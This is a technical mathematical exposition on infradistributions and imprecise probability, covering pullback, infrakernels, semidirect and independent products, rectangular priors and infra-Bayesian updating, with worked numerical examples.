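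Statisticians were combining beliefs by intersection and union long before infradistributions. De Cooman and Troffaes (2004), in *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, studied the corresponding rules, conjunction and disjunction, for combining expert assessments that may conflict. Bronevich (2015), in *Generalization of the conjunction rule for aggregating contradictory sources of information*, calls sources "contradictory" if their credal sets do not intersect, and extends the conjunction rule to them with a wider notion of credal set. An agent with such sources can instead use union or mixture. For the two incompatible coins, the union is [0.1, 0.8] and the even mixture is [0.3, 0.5].

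### Pullback

Pullback runs in the opposite direction to pushforward. The agent has a belief h about the output g(x) and knows the map g, and it wants a belief about the input x that adds nothing to this. The pullback is the least informative such belief. Its set contains every a-measure on the inputs that becomes a member of H when we push it forward. Its functional gives f the value

the supremum of h(f′) over all f′ with f′(g(x)) ≤ f(x) for every x.

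Here f′ is a reward on outputs that is never greater than f on the corresponding input. When the spaces are finite, the best choice for f′ at each output is the smallest value of f among the inputs that lead to it, since the agent has no information about which of them occurred.

Suppose a map sends a and b to "not c", and "not c" is believed to have a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The pullback of this belief contains every distribution on a, b and c that gives a and b a total probability in this range. A reward of x on a, y on b and z on c is therefore worth the same as a reward of min(x, y) on "not c" and z on c.

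Pushing this forward again gives back the range from 0.5 to 0.8. This always happens, because any reward on outputs that is at most f at every reachable output has value at most h(f), and f itself has value h(f).

Pushing forward and then pulling back loses information. The credal set generated by μ1 and μ2 has the pushforward [0.5, 0.8], and pulling that back gives the set we just computed.

| Reward of 1 on | Original credal set | After pushing forward and pulling back |
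|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 0 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For example, the new set contains (0, 0.5, 0.5), which assigns probability 0 to a. The agent has kept its belief about whether c happens but lost everything it knew about a and b separately. In general, pushing forward and then pulling back gives a set that contains the original, because the pullback is the closed convex hull of all the infradistributions that have the same pushforward. If g never sends two inputs to the same output, the two sets are equal.

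Two conditions ensure that the pullback exists. First, h must not depend on rewards at outputs that g cannot produce. If every input leads to heads but h gives tails a probability of at least 0.4, no belief about inputs is consistent with h. In the formula, f′ can then take any value t on tails, so the constant function 0 would get a value of at least 0.4t for every t.

Second, g must be proper, which means that the inputs leading to any compact set of outputs form a compact set. A map that sends every positive integer to the same output y is not proper. An agent certain of y would have learned nothing about the integer, so the pullback would be complete ignorance about the integers. A map that sends 1 and 2 to 1, 3 and 4 to 2, and so on is proper, because only finitely many integers lead to any finite set of outputs. On a compact input space, every continuous map is proper.

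The map from a pair (x, y) to x is proper only if the space of y is compact, so one cannot always pull back a belief about x to a belief about pairs. But intersecting the would-be pullbacks of a belief about x and a belief about y restores compactness and gives the free product of the two beliefs.

### Which types survive

All five operations preserve the 1-Lipschitz, homogeneous, cohomogeneous, C-additive and crisp types, which are defined by conditions on λ and b. Pushforward and pullback do not change any point's scale λ or offset b. Mixture and union preserve the identities for h. For example, if h₁ and h₂ both double when the rewards double, so do their average and their minimum. In an intersection, the lowest offset for a given measure is the larger of its lowest offsets in the two sets. For cohomogeneous infradistributions, both of these are 1 − λ, so the intersection's lowest offset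 is also 1 − λ.

If the two infradistributions have different types, the result has every type they share. A mixture of a crisp infradistribution and a homogeneous one is therefore homogeneous.

The narrower types behave less uniformly. In the table, C₁ and C₂ are the sets of possible outcomes of two sharp infradistributions.

| Operation | Starting from sharp infradistributions | Starting from single probability distributions |
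|---|---|---|
| Pushforward | Sharp, on the image of C₁ | A single distribution |
| Mixture | Not sharp, unless C₁ = C₂ | A single distribution |
| Union | Sharp, on C₁ ∪ C₂ | A set, unless the two are equal |
| Intersection | Sharp, on C₁ ∩ C₂, if this is not empty | Does not exist, unless the two are equal |
| Pullback | Sharp, on the inputs that lead to C₁ | Usually a set |

Mixture does not preserve sharpness because it introduces probabilities other than 0 and 1. Mixing certainty of heads and certainty of tails equally gives a fair coin, whereas their union is complete ignorance about the coin.

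## Infrakernels and semidirect products

A belief about two quantities often consists of a belief about the first and, for each value of the first, a belief about the second. Suppose a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6 lands out of sight, and a sensor reports which side is up. The sensor is right with probability between 0.8 and 1, and its accuracy may differ between heads and tails. In probability theory, the second part is a Markov kernel, a function that gives each x a probability distribution on Y. An infrakernel K instead gives each x an infradistribution K(x) on Y. In the example, K(heads) is the belief that the report is "heads" with probability at least 0.8.

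### Two worst cases in a row

The semidirect product h⋉K joins the two parts into one infradistribution on pairs (x, y):

(h⋉K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

Here f(x, ·) is the reward as a function of y with x held fixed. For each x, we first find the worst-case value of this reward under K(x). These values form a reward function on X, and h gives its worst-case value.

| Reward of 1 if | Worst case after heads | Worst case after tails | Value under h⋉K |
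|---|---|---|---|
| The report is "heads" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| The report is "tails" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| The report is right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The coin lands heads | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If h and every K(x) are crisp, the set form of h⋉K contains every joint distribution we can build by picking a distribution for x from h and, for each x, a conditional distribution for y from K(x). The choices for different x need not match. In the first row, for example, the worst-case sensor is right 80% of the time after heads and always right after tails.

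The general set form also has to carry scales and offsets. Let a selection s assign to each x one a-measure (mₓ, bₓ) from the set of K(x). It must be measurable, so that we can integrate over x, and its scales and offsets must stay below some bound. Each a-measure (m, b) in H and each selection together give an a-measure on pairs. Its mass at (x, y) is the mass of m at x times the mass of mₓ at y, and its offset is b plus the integral of bₓ against m. The value of f is then

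b + the integral over x of [mₓ(f(x, ·)) + bₓ] against m.

Minimising the bracket at each x gives K(x)(f(x, ·)). Minimising over (m, b) then gives h applied to this function of x, so the set matches the functional.

For example, suppose the agent's belief about two outcomes, a and b, depends on the coin. After tails, a is certain. After heads, the agent has the updated belief from the three-outcome game in which the payoff at c was 0.5. The corners of that belief, written as (mass on a, mass on b; offset), are (0.154, 0.615; 0.231) and (0.923, 0.308; 0). If we choose p = 0.3 and the first corner, the joint a-measure has mass 0.046 on (heads, a), 0.185 on (heads, b) and 0.7 on (tails, a). Its offset is 0.3 × 0.231 = 0.069.

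If h and every K(x) are 1-Lipschitz, so is h⋉K, and the same holds for homogeneity, cohomogeneity, C-additivity, crispness and sharpness. In the cohomogeneous case, mₓ has total mass 1 − bₓ, so the mass lost at each x in the second stage is added to the offset, and the joint scale and offset still sum to 1. In the sharp case, h⋉K gives the worst case over the pairs (x, y) in which x is possible and y is possible given x. For example, if x ranges over [0, 1] and y over [0, x], the possible pairs form a triangle.

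### The three conditions

On infinite spaces, K must meet three conditions:

1. Some finite number bounds the Lipschitz constants of all the K(x).
2. If xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every test function f.
3. For every compact set of x and every ε > 0, a single compact subset of Y is an ε-almost-support for all the K(x) with x in that set.

Without the first condition, the inner function may be unbounded, and h is defined only for bounded functions. For example, suppose Y has one outcome and, for each positive integer n, K(n) assigns the value 4ⁿr to every negative reward r. The inner function for the reward −1 then takes the values −4, −16, −64 and so on. In a mixture with fixed weights, the Lipschitz constants can grow if their weighted average is finite, but an infrakernel must work with every h.

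Without the second condition, the inner function may be discontinuous. For example, if K(0) is certain tails and K(x) is certain heads for every x in (0, 1], a bet on heads is worth 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and h is not defined for that function either.

The third condition is needed to ensure that the product has compact almost-support. Let x be 0 or one of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and let y be a positive integer. Define K(0)(f) = f(1) and K(1/n)(f) = min(f(1), f(n) + n). The first two conditions hold because the Lipschitz constants are all 1 and because, for any bounded f, f(n) + n exceeds f(1) once n is large, so K(1/n)(f) = K(0)(f). But if the agent is completely ignorant about x, its belief about y assigns f the value min(f(1), minₙ(f(n) + n)). Like the minimum of f(n) + n − 1, this functional has no compact almost-support, so it is not an infradistribution in the December sense.

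*LBIT proofs 3 propositions 19 22*, an appendix to the December 2020 sequel, uses all three conditions to show that the inner function is continuous. If xₙ converges to x, the points xₙ and x form a compact set, so the third condition gives a compact subset of Y that nearly determines all the values involved. On that subset, f(xₙ, ·) converges uniformly to f(x, ·). By the shared Lipschitz bound, K(xₙ)(f(xₙ, ·)) then gets close to K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)), which converges to K(x)(f(x, ·)) by the second condition.

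The same appendix shows that the Lipschitz constant of h⋉K is at most the constant of h times the bound for K. If every K(x) is a single probability distribution, only the second condition needs checking, because the first holds with the bound 1 and the third follows from the second. With a suitable distance between infradistributions, the three conditions are almost equivalent to K being a bounded continuous map.

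### Recovering the belief about x

Projecting an ordinary joint distribution onto x gives back the distribution of x used to build it, but projecting h⋉K onto x does not always give back h. For fixed x, a reward f(x) that does not depend on y is a constant, so its value under h⋉K is h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x))), where K(x) is applied to the constant function with value f(x). This equals h(f) if every K(x) is C-additive, meaning that K(x)(c) = c for every constant c.

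The kernel with the updated belief after heads is not C-additive. It values the constant 0.5 at 0.615 after heads and at 0.5 after tails. A reward of 0.5 on both sides of the coin is worth 0.5 under h, but under h⋉K it is worth

0.3 × 0.615 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.535.

The product can also give a reward too low a value. A reward of 2 on heads and 0 on tails is worth 0.6 under h. After heads, the kernel assigns the constant 2 a value of only 1.769, so the product gives 0.3 × 1.769 = 0.531. Neither reward depends on a or b, but the kernel's scales and offsets have changed the agent's belief about the coin.

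C-additivity is also necessary for the projection to work for every h. If K(x) changes the value of some constant, then when h is certainty of that x, the projected product also gives that constant the wrong value. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, K(x) only has to preserve the constants in that range. The belief left by updating the same game when c had reward 1 preserves them, although it is not C-additive.

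### Pushforward along a kernel and credal priors

Projecting h⋉K onto y gives the pushforward of h along K:

K∗(h)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f)).

In the sensor example, the report is "heads" with probability at least 0.24 and "tails" with probability at least 0.32, so the probability of "heads" lies between 0.24 and 0.68. If the sensor were right exactly 90% of the time, K would be a Markov kernel, and the probability that the report is "heads" would be 0.1 + 0.8p, which lies between 0.34 and 0.58. For a Markov kernel, the set form passes each measure in H through the kernel and leaves its offset unchanged.

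A mixture of hypotheses is a pushforward. Let x index the hypotheses K(x), and let h be an ordinary probability distribution over the indices. Then K∗(h) assigns each function the average of the values the hypotheses give it, weighted by h. For an agent that has no exact prior, h can also be a credal set. Kosoy and Appel call such an h an infraprior.

Suppose again that the coin's chance of heads lies in [0.3, 0.6] under the first hypothesis and in [0.5, 0.8] under the second, and let the weight of the first be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. A bet on heads is worth 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so its value is lowest when the first has weight 0.75. A bet on tails is worth 0.4 under the first and 0.2 under the second, so its value is lowest when the first has weight 0.25.

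| Weight of the first hypothesis | Value of a bet on heads | Value of a bet on tails | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 (mixture) | 0.4 | 0.3 | [0.4, 0.7] |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | [0.35, 0.75] |
| Anything from 0 to 1 (union) | 0.3 | 0.2 | [0.3, 0.8] |

Mixture and union are therefore the two extremes of one operation, and the agent can choose how vague to make its prior between them to suit its evidence.

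### Products of two beliefs

Suppose an agent has a belief h₁ about x and an unrelated belief h₂ about y. Probability theory has one obvious joint distribution for them, the product, but infradistributions have several candidates, which can assign different values to the same reward.

The direct product h₁ × h₂ is the semidirect product with the constant kernel K(x) = h₂. It always exists, and it is associative but not commutative. For example, let x be a fair coin and y a bit about which the agent knows nothing, with reward 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the coin comes first, the worst-case y can depend on x and never match it, so the worst-case expected reward is 0. If the bit comes first, the coin is fair for either value of the bit, so the worst-case expected reward is 0.5.

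The free product is the intersection of the two pullbacks, so it contains every joint a-measure whose projection onto x is in H₁ and whose projection onto y is in H₂. For two probability distributions, it contains every joint distribution with those marginals, however correlated. In the example, it contains the distribution in which the bit is always the opposite of the coin, so the worst-case expected reward is 0.

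Appel later added the independent product for crisp beliefs. It contains the joint distributions in which y has a distribution from h₂ conditional on any value of x, and x has a distribution from h₁ conditional on any value of y. In the example, the coin must be fair whatever the bit is, so the reward is worth 0.5.

| Reward of 1 if x and y match | x first | y first | Free product | Independent product |
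|---|---|---|---|---|
| x fair, y unknown | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both with a chance of heads in [0.3, 0.6] | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.354 |

In the last row, the worst case with x first gives x a 0.6 chance of heads and y a 0.3 chance of heads after heads and 0.6 after tails. Given that y is tails, x then has a 0.42/0.58 ≈ 0.72 chance of heads. h₁ rules this out, so the independent product excludes this distribution. The independent product is exactly the intersection of the two direct products, because mixing conditionals from h₁ gives a marginal that is also in h₁. Its values are therefore never below those of either direct product.

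The independent product still allows some correlation. If each coin had a fixed chance of heads in [0.3, 0.6] and they were tossed separately, they would match with probability at least 0.46. The independent product's lower bound of 0.354 is smaller because the conditional distributions may vary within their sets.

The free product does not always exist. A joint a-measure and its projections have the same scale and offset, so H₁ and H₂ must contain points that agree in both. Suppose h₁ is the updated belief with corners of scale 0.769 and 1.231, and h₂ is a fair coin, whose only scale is 1. The points of H₁ with scale 1 have offsets of at least 0.115, so the free product would give the constant 0 an expectation of 0.115, but normalization requires 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the free product exists if both beliefs are homogeneous or both are 1-Lipschitz. If both are C-additive, the free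 product also projects back to h₁ and h₂, as the direct product does.

### Peng's independence

Peng's definition of independence uses the direct product formula, with losses in place of rewards. Y is independent from X if we can compute the expected loss of any function of both by taking the sublinear expectation over Y with X held fixed, and then over X. The bit is therefore independent from the coin in the coin-first order, and the coin is independent from the bit in the other order.

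Peng shows that the relation is not symmetric even when X and Y have the same range of distributions. For example, let each variable be 1 or −1 with probability q/2 each and 0 otherwise, where q lies in [0.4, 1], and let the reward be XY². With X first, the worst expected reward is 0.4 if X = 1, since Y² has a mean of at least 0.4, and −1 if X = −1, since Y² has a mean of at most 1. Averaging over X gives (q/2)(0.4 − 1), which is −0.3 when q = 1, the worst case. With Y first, X has mean 0 for every value of Y, so the expected reward is 0.

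The order makes sense when x happens before y, because whatever determines y may then respond to x. It is harder to justify when neither comes first, and the independent product treats them alike.

### When expectations factorise

For two independent random variables, the expected value of f(x)g(y) is the expected value of f times that of g. Appel proved the same identity for the independent product of crisp beliefs:

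value of f·g = h₁(f) · h₂(g).

Suppose f and g are non-negative. Under any joint distribution in the set, the mean of g given x is at least h₂(g) for every x, so the mean of f·g is at least h₂(g) times the mean of f, and therefore at least h₂(g)·h₁(f). The product of the worst distribution for f and the worst distribution for g attains this bound.

Appel's statement allows any real-valued functions, but the identity fails for f = −1. Let y be a coin with a chance of heads in [0.3, 0.6], and let g be a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The worst-case expectation of f·g is −0.6, while h₁(−1)·h₂(g) = −0.3. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the best and worst cases, so the theorem needs a restriction on signs, which rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy.

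With that restriction, the direct products factorise as well. If h₂ is crisp, then h₂(f(x)·g) = f(x)·h₂(g) for each x, and if h₁ is crisp, then h₁(f·h₂(g)) = h₁(f)·h₂(g). The free product does not factorise. Two independent fair coins both land heads with probability 0.25, but the worst-case probability over the free product is 0. The identity therefore distinguishes the free product from the other products, but it does not determine which of those to use.

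The independent, direct and free products all have the same entropy. Appel proved that the entropy of the independent product is the sum of the two entropies. This sum is also the entropy of the direct and free products, because in each set the joint distribution with the highest entropy makes x and y independent.

### Infinitely many stages

An agent that acts for an unlimited time needs a belief about an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, …. Suppose that for each n, a kernel Kₙ assigns to every history x₀, …, xₙ an infradistribution on the next term, xₙ₊₁. For any finite n, we can combine K₀, …, Kₙ one at a time into a single infrakernel from x₀ to x₁, …, xₙ₊₁.

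A reward f on infinite sequences may depend on every term, but the folded kernel can only evaluate functions of the terms it covers. Kosoy and Appel therefore fix a nonempty compact set Cᵢ of possible values for each xᵢ, replace f by its lowest value over all tails drawn from these sets, and evaluate the result with the folded kernel. The infinite semidirect product assigns f the limit of these values as the number of stages grows.

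The sets Cᵢ must be compact because otherwise the shortened function may be discontinuous. Let x lie in [0, 1], let y be a positive integer, and let f = max(0, 1 − xy). The minimum of f over all y is 1 at x = 0 and 0 for every other x. The minimum over y ≤ N is max(0, 1 − Nx), which is continuous.

Surprisingly, the choice of compact sets doesn't affect the limit. Suppose each term is a coin toss whose chance of heads is in [0.3, 0.6] and may depend on the earlier tosses, and heads on toss i gives a reward of 2⁻ⁱ. The limit is the same whether we fill in the remaining tosses with their worst case, all tails, or use compact sets that contain only heads.

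| Tosses covered | Value if the tail is all tails | Value if the tail is all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 0.2997 | 0.3007 |

Both columns converge to 0.3. In general, f is uniformly continuous on any compact set of sequences, so terms far enough along hardly affect it. On non-compact spaces, the proof also needs a compact set of sequences such that the values of f outside it hardly affect the expectation. It allows the first kernel an error of ε/2, the second ε/4, the third ε/8, and so on. At each stage it finds a compact set that is an almost-support for all the histories chosen so far. The product of these sets is compact, and the total error is at most ε.

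The December 2020 theorem requires every kernel to be C-additive. Adding later stages then doesn't change the expectation of a reward that depends only on the first few terms, because each new kernel maps a constant to itself. For the same reason, projecting the infinite product onto finitely many terms gives the finite product. If the kernels are also all homogeneous, the infinite product is too, and the same holds for cohomogeneous, crisp and sharp kernels.

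Without this requirement, small distortions can accumulate. Suppose every stage uses the updated belief that assigns the constant 0.5 a value of 0.615. After two stages the value is 0.704, after ten it is 0.964, and in the limit it is 1. The value of the constant 0.01 also tends to 1, though more slowly, while the constant 0 stays at 0. The limit is therefore discontinuous at 0, so it is not Lipschitz. The value of the constant −0.01 decreases without bound.

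### The relaxed conditions

Kosoy and Appel weakened the requirements in April 2021, partly to allow kernels that return a contradiction. *Proofs theorem 1* contains the new theorem, and the table compares its conditions with the old ones.

| | December 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the kernel | Infradistributions | Inframeasures, which need not be normalised |
| Dependence on the history | Continuous | Lower semicontinuous |
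| Lipschitz constant | 1, which follows from C-additivity | At most 1 |
| Constants | K(c) = c | K(c) ≥ c, and K(1) = 1 if rewards lie in [0, 1] |
| Compact almost-support | Shared over compact sets of histories | The same |

A lower semicontinuous function may have a lower value at a point than the nearby values approach, but never a higher one. For example, K(x) may be certainty of heads when x > 0 and complete ignorance about the coin when x = 0. The value of a bet that pays 1 on heads then drops from 1 to 0 at x = 0. The belief h extends uniquely to lower semicontinuous functions that are bounded below.

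A kernel can return a contradiction to mark an outcome as impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ⊥, the contradiction, be the inframeasure that assigns every reward function the value 1. Every point in its set guarantees at least the maximum reward, so ⊥ never determines the worst case. Suppose the agent learns "not c" in the three-outcome game. Define a kernel that leaves a and b as they are and sends c to ⊥. The pushforward of h along this kernel assigns the value h(x, y, 1) to a reward function that is x on a and y on b. This is the raw update with g = 1, so updates of this kind are pushforwards that send the excluded outcomes to ⊥. The old theorem does not cover ⊥, because ⊥ is not normalised, but ⊥ meets the new conditions.

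The gain is smaller for ordinary infradistributions with unbounded rewards. As we saw, h(c) is at most c for constants c outside [0, 1], and the new condition makes it at least c, so h(c) = c. Between 0 and 1, h(c) cannot exceed c because h(0) = 0 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The new conditions therefore still force such kernels to be C-additive.

Constants may now rise, so a reward that depends only on the first few terms can gain value at every stage, and the old argument that its value stops changing no longer applies. The proof needs only that the values do not oscillate. *Proofs theorem 1* shows that, for suitable compact sets, once the sequence reaches a value, it never falls below that value by more than 4ε times the largest absolute reward. Since ε is arbitrary, the values either converge or grow to infinity. For instance, if every kernel adds a guaranteed reward of 0.1,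 the constant 0 is worth 0.1n after n stages and has infinite value under the infinite product. With rewards in [0, 1], the values cannot exceed 1, so they always converge.

*Proofs theorem 4* applies the new theorem to decision processes with hidden states, where a kernel gives the next observation and state for each state and action. For a fixed policy, the infinite product turns the kernel and a belief about the first state into a belief about whole histories of actions and observations.

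## Conditional beliefs and Bayes' rule

A semidirect product builds a joint belief from a belief about x and a conditional belief about y. By the disintegration theorem, every ordinary joint probability distribution on X × Y can also be split into its marginal distribution on X and a Markov kernel from X to Y. For example, μ1 = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) gives "not c" a probability of 0.5, and after "not c" its kernel gives a and b probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The kernel is unique except at values of x that together have probability 0, where any conditional distribution will do.

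Credal sets have no such theorem. Let x be a fair coin and let y be a bit that is 1 with an unknown probability q, independently of x. The credal set has one joint distribution for each q between 0 and 1. Under each of them x and y match with probability 0.5, so a reward of 1 for a match has a worst-case expected value of 0.5. The marginal belief about x is the fair coin, and after either value of x, q can be anything between 0 and 1. Combining the marginal with these conditional beliefs gives the direct product with x first, which no longer requires q to be the same for both values of x. The worst case is then 0, because y can always differ from x.

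The same set does decompose if y comes first, as complete ignorance about y followed by a fair coin. A single distribution always decomposes in both orders, and comparing the two gives Bayes' rule. For a credal set, a conditional belief may exist when we condition on one variable but not when we condition on the other.

### The smallest larger set that decomposes

Appel proved in 2022 that every crisp infradistribution on a joint space is contained in a smallest one that decomposes. The larger set's belief about x is the projection of the original. If x has finitely many values, its K(x) contains the original members' conditional distributions given x. The larger set therefore contains every joint distribution that combines one original member's marginal with conditionals from others. For the coin and the bit, it contains all joint distributions in which x is fair.

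If x is continuous, a single value of x usually has probability 0, so the conditional distribution there is arbitrary and we cannot just collect the conditionals of the credal set's members. Appel instead works with closed sets of pairs (x, ν), where ν is a distribution on Y. Such a set encloses a joint distribution μ if it contains (x, μ given x) for all x outside some set of probability 0, so changing the conditionals at a few isolated points makes no difference. The allowed conditionals are those in the intersection of all closed sets that enclose every member of the credal set, and K(x) is the credal set they generate at x.

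For example, let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let y be 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The ordinary kernel jumps at 0.5, so it is not an infrakernel. The smallest closed set contains "0 for certain" for x up to 0.5 and "1 for certain" from 0.5 on. It contains both at 0.5, so K(0.5) is complete ignorance about y. This K is lower semicontinuous, as the relaxed conditions of 2021 require. The joint belief is unchanged because x = 0.5 has probability 0.

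### Rectangular sets of priors

Economists had arrived at this enlargement by asking when an agent with a credal set keeps to its plans. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, fix the order in which information arrives and call a set of priors rectangular if it contains every prior that combines one member's probabilities for the next step with other members' conditionals after that step. They prove that an agent who always judges by the worst case over a set of priors is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent conditions each prior separately.

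In the three-outcome game, the set generated by μ1 and μ2 is not rectangular. The probability s of "not c" ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, and the conditional probability t of a given "not c" ranges from 0.2 to 0.75, but each s occurs with only one t. The smallest rectangular set containing it includes every combination of s and t in these ranges, such as s = 0.8 with t = 0.2, which gives the distribution (0.16, 0.64, 0.2).

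| Reward at c | Original set: bet on a, on b | Rectangular set: bet on a, on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.35, 0.3 | 0.26, 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.36, 0.4 |

With the rectangular set, the agent plans to bet on b in every row. After "not c" the conditional worst cases are still 0.2 and 0.25, so it follows the plan. But when c pays 1, it has given up a bet worth 0.6 under its original beliefs for one worth 0.4.

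The enlargement can also discard information the agent has. Epstein and Schneider discuss an Ellsberg urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The chance of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and the agent first learns whether the ball is green. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 in every prior, but in the smallest rectangular set it ranges from 0.2 to 0.56. The enlargement reverses the usual preference for a bet on "blue or green" over one on "red or green", and Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. If the agent first learned whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

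Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, view the priors as the opinions of a group of experts. They add experts until the set is rectangular and recommend this as a way to combine opinions without sure regret.

Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency by removing priors, whereas Kosoy and Appel's update neither adds nor removes priors. Epstein and Schneider's theorem does not apply to Kosoy and Appel's update because one of the theorem's axioms requires preferences after an observation to ignore what would have happened otherwise. The a-measure update violates this axiom because it depends on the reward g at c.

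Rectangularity is less of a drawback when the agent's beliefs are already about single steps. Epstein and Schneider's example is a random walk that moves up or down by 1, where the chance of moving up lies in an interval, say [0.4, 0.6], at every step. If this chance may change from step to step, the set is rectangular, and a bet that two successive steps go the same way is worth 0.4. If the chance is unknown but fixed, the set is not rectangular and the bet is worth 0.5.

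Robust Markov decision processes make the same distinction. Their transition probabilities are rectangular if the choice of probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. An agent can then plan backwards, with

V(s) = the maximum over actions of the worst-case expected value of (reward + γ·V(next state)),

where γ is the discount factor. For a fixed policy, this recursion evaluates a repeated semidirect product with crisp kernels. Without rectangularity, it can give too low a value, as it does for the walk with a fixed chance.

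### Updating a belief that already decomposes

Kosoy and Appel's infra-disintegration theorem does not decompose arbitrary infradistributions. It shows that if a joint belief already has the form h⋉K, then its update has the form h′⋉K′. The likelihood L and the off-event reward g may depend on both x and y. The theorem uses two functions of x, which are the z and P of the update rule applied to K(x) alone:

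- β(x) = K(x)((1 − L)g) is the value at x if the agent receives 0 after the observation.
- α(x) = K(x)(L + (1 − L)g) − β(x) is how much this value rises if the agent receives 1 instead of 0.

K′(x) is K(x) updated on L and g with x held fixed. The new belief about x is

h′(f) = [h(αf + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)].

To see why, let v(x) be the value that K′(x) gives to some reward. The update that produced K′(x) subtracted β(x) and divided by α(x), so K(x) gave the value α(x)v(x) + β(x) before that rescaling. Applying h to this function gives the unrescaled value for the whole joint belief, which the other terms then rescale once for all x. Without α and β, h would be applied to values shifted and scaled by different amounts for different x.

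For example, suppose the coin with p between 0.3 and 0.6 decides which game the agent plays. After heads, the outcome's distribution is in the set generated by μ1 and μ2. After tails, it is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The agent does not see the coin but learns "not c", and the reward for c would have been 1.

| Coin | β | α | Value under K′: bet on a, on b | α × value + β: bet on a, on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
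| Heads | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

The last column contains the prior values of the two plans after each side of the coin. Applying h gives 0.53 for the bet on a (at p = 0.3) and 0.64 for the bet on b (at p = 0.6). Since h(β) = 0.32 and h(α + β) = 1, the updated values are 0.21/0.68 = 0.309 and 0.32/0.68 = 0.471. The agent has also learned about the coin, so the value of a bet on heads has risen from 0.3 to 0.485 and the value of a bet on tails has fallen from 0.4 to 0.294.

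*LBIT Proofs 5*, another appendix to the December 2020 sequel, treats the case α(x) = 0 separately because K′(x) does not exist there. In that case, rewards between 0 and 1 cannot affect the value at x, but negative rewards, which the theorem's statement allows, can. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the outcome is certainly a after tails, while after heads there is complete ignorance between a and c. Suppose also that c has reward 0 and the agent learns "not c". A reward of r on a after heads contributes only when r is negative, so α(heads) = 0. The theorem's h′ omits heads, but the actual update still includes a loss there. The theorem therefore needs either nonnegative rewards or an α that is positive everywhere.

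K′ can also fail to be an infrakernel in the strict sense, because dividing by α(x) may produce arbitrarily large scales. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let K(x) be the credal set generated by (x, 0, 1 − x) and (0, 1, 0). If c pays 0 and the agent learns "not c", then α(x) = x and

K′(x)(f) = min(f(a), f(b)/x).

The Lipschitz constant is 1/x, which is unbounded near 0. However, h′ has density 2x, which gives little weight to points near 0, so the average Lipschitz constant is the integral of 2x · (1/x), which is 2. As in a mixture with fixed weights, a finite average is enough here. *LBIT Proofs 5* shows that K′ keeps the other two properties of an infrakernel where α is positive. On any compact set of such x, α has a positive minimum, so 1/α is bounded.

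The theorem is also the reason the update rule allows likelihoods between 0 and 1. Let y record whether the agent makes the observation, which happens with probability L(x) at x. Updating on "observed" is then a yes-or-no update, with α = L and β = (1 − L)g. Substituting these into the formula for h′ gives the general update rule for h. If the likelihood at x is uncertain, between l and u, then α is l when g = 0 and u when g = 1.

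### Bayes' rule for a mixture

Now let x be the index i of a hypothesis. Hypothesis i has the functional hᵢ and the prior weight ζᵢ, and L and g depend only on the outcome. Write

βᵢ = hᵢ((1 − L)g) and Pᵢ = hᵢ(L + (1 − L)g) − βᵢ.

Before rescaling, the mixture gives f the value of the sum of ζᵢ(Pᵢ·hᵢ′(f) + βᵢ), where hᵢ′ is the updated hypothesis. The value of the constant 0 is the sum of ζᵢβᵢ. Subtracting it cancels every βᵢ, and dividing by the sum of ζᵢPᵢ gives

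updated value of f = (sum of ζᵢPᵢ·hᵢ′(f)) / (sum of ζᵢPᵢ).

We can therefore update each hypothesis separately and multiply its weight by Pᵢ. If hᵢ is a single distribution, Pᵢ is the probability it gave the observation, and the formula is exactly Bayes' rule. In general, Pᵢ depends on g. Suppose the set from μ1 and μ2 and the distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5) are two hypotheses with equal prior weights, and the agent learns "not c".

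| Reward at c | P of the set from μ1 and μ2 | P of (0, 0.5, 0.5) | New weight of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.565 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.615 |

The same evidence thus supports the set more strongly when the missed reward was larger. A hypothesis with Pᵢ = 0 loses all its weight, whatever its prior weight.

Evidence can also arrive in parts. If the agent updates on L and then on L′ with the same g, the reward function inside h is

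L(L′f + (1 − L′)g) + (1 − L)g = LL′f + (1 − LL′)g.

This is a single update on LL′, so the order of the two observations does not matter.

### When the prior is a credal set

Now let the prior be a credal set of weights, with worst-case expectation Z. *LBIT Proofs 6* gives the updated belief as

[Z(Pᵢ·hᵢ′(f) + βᵢ) − Z(βᵢ)] / [Z(Pᵢ + βᵢ) − Z(βᵢ)],

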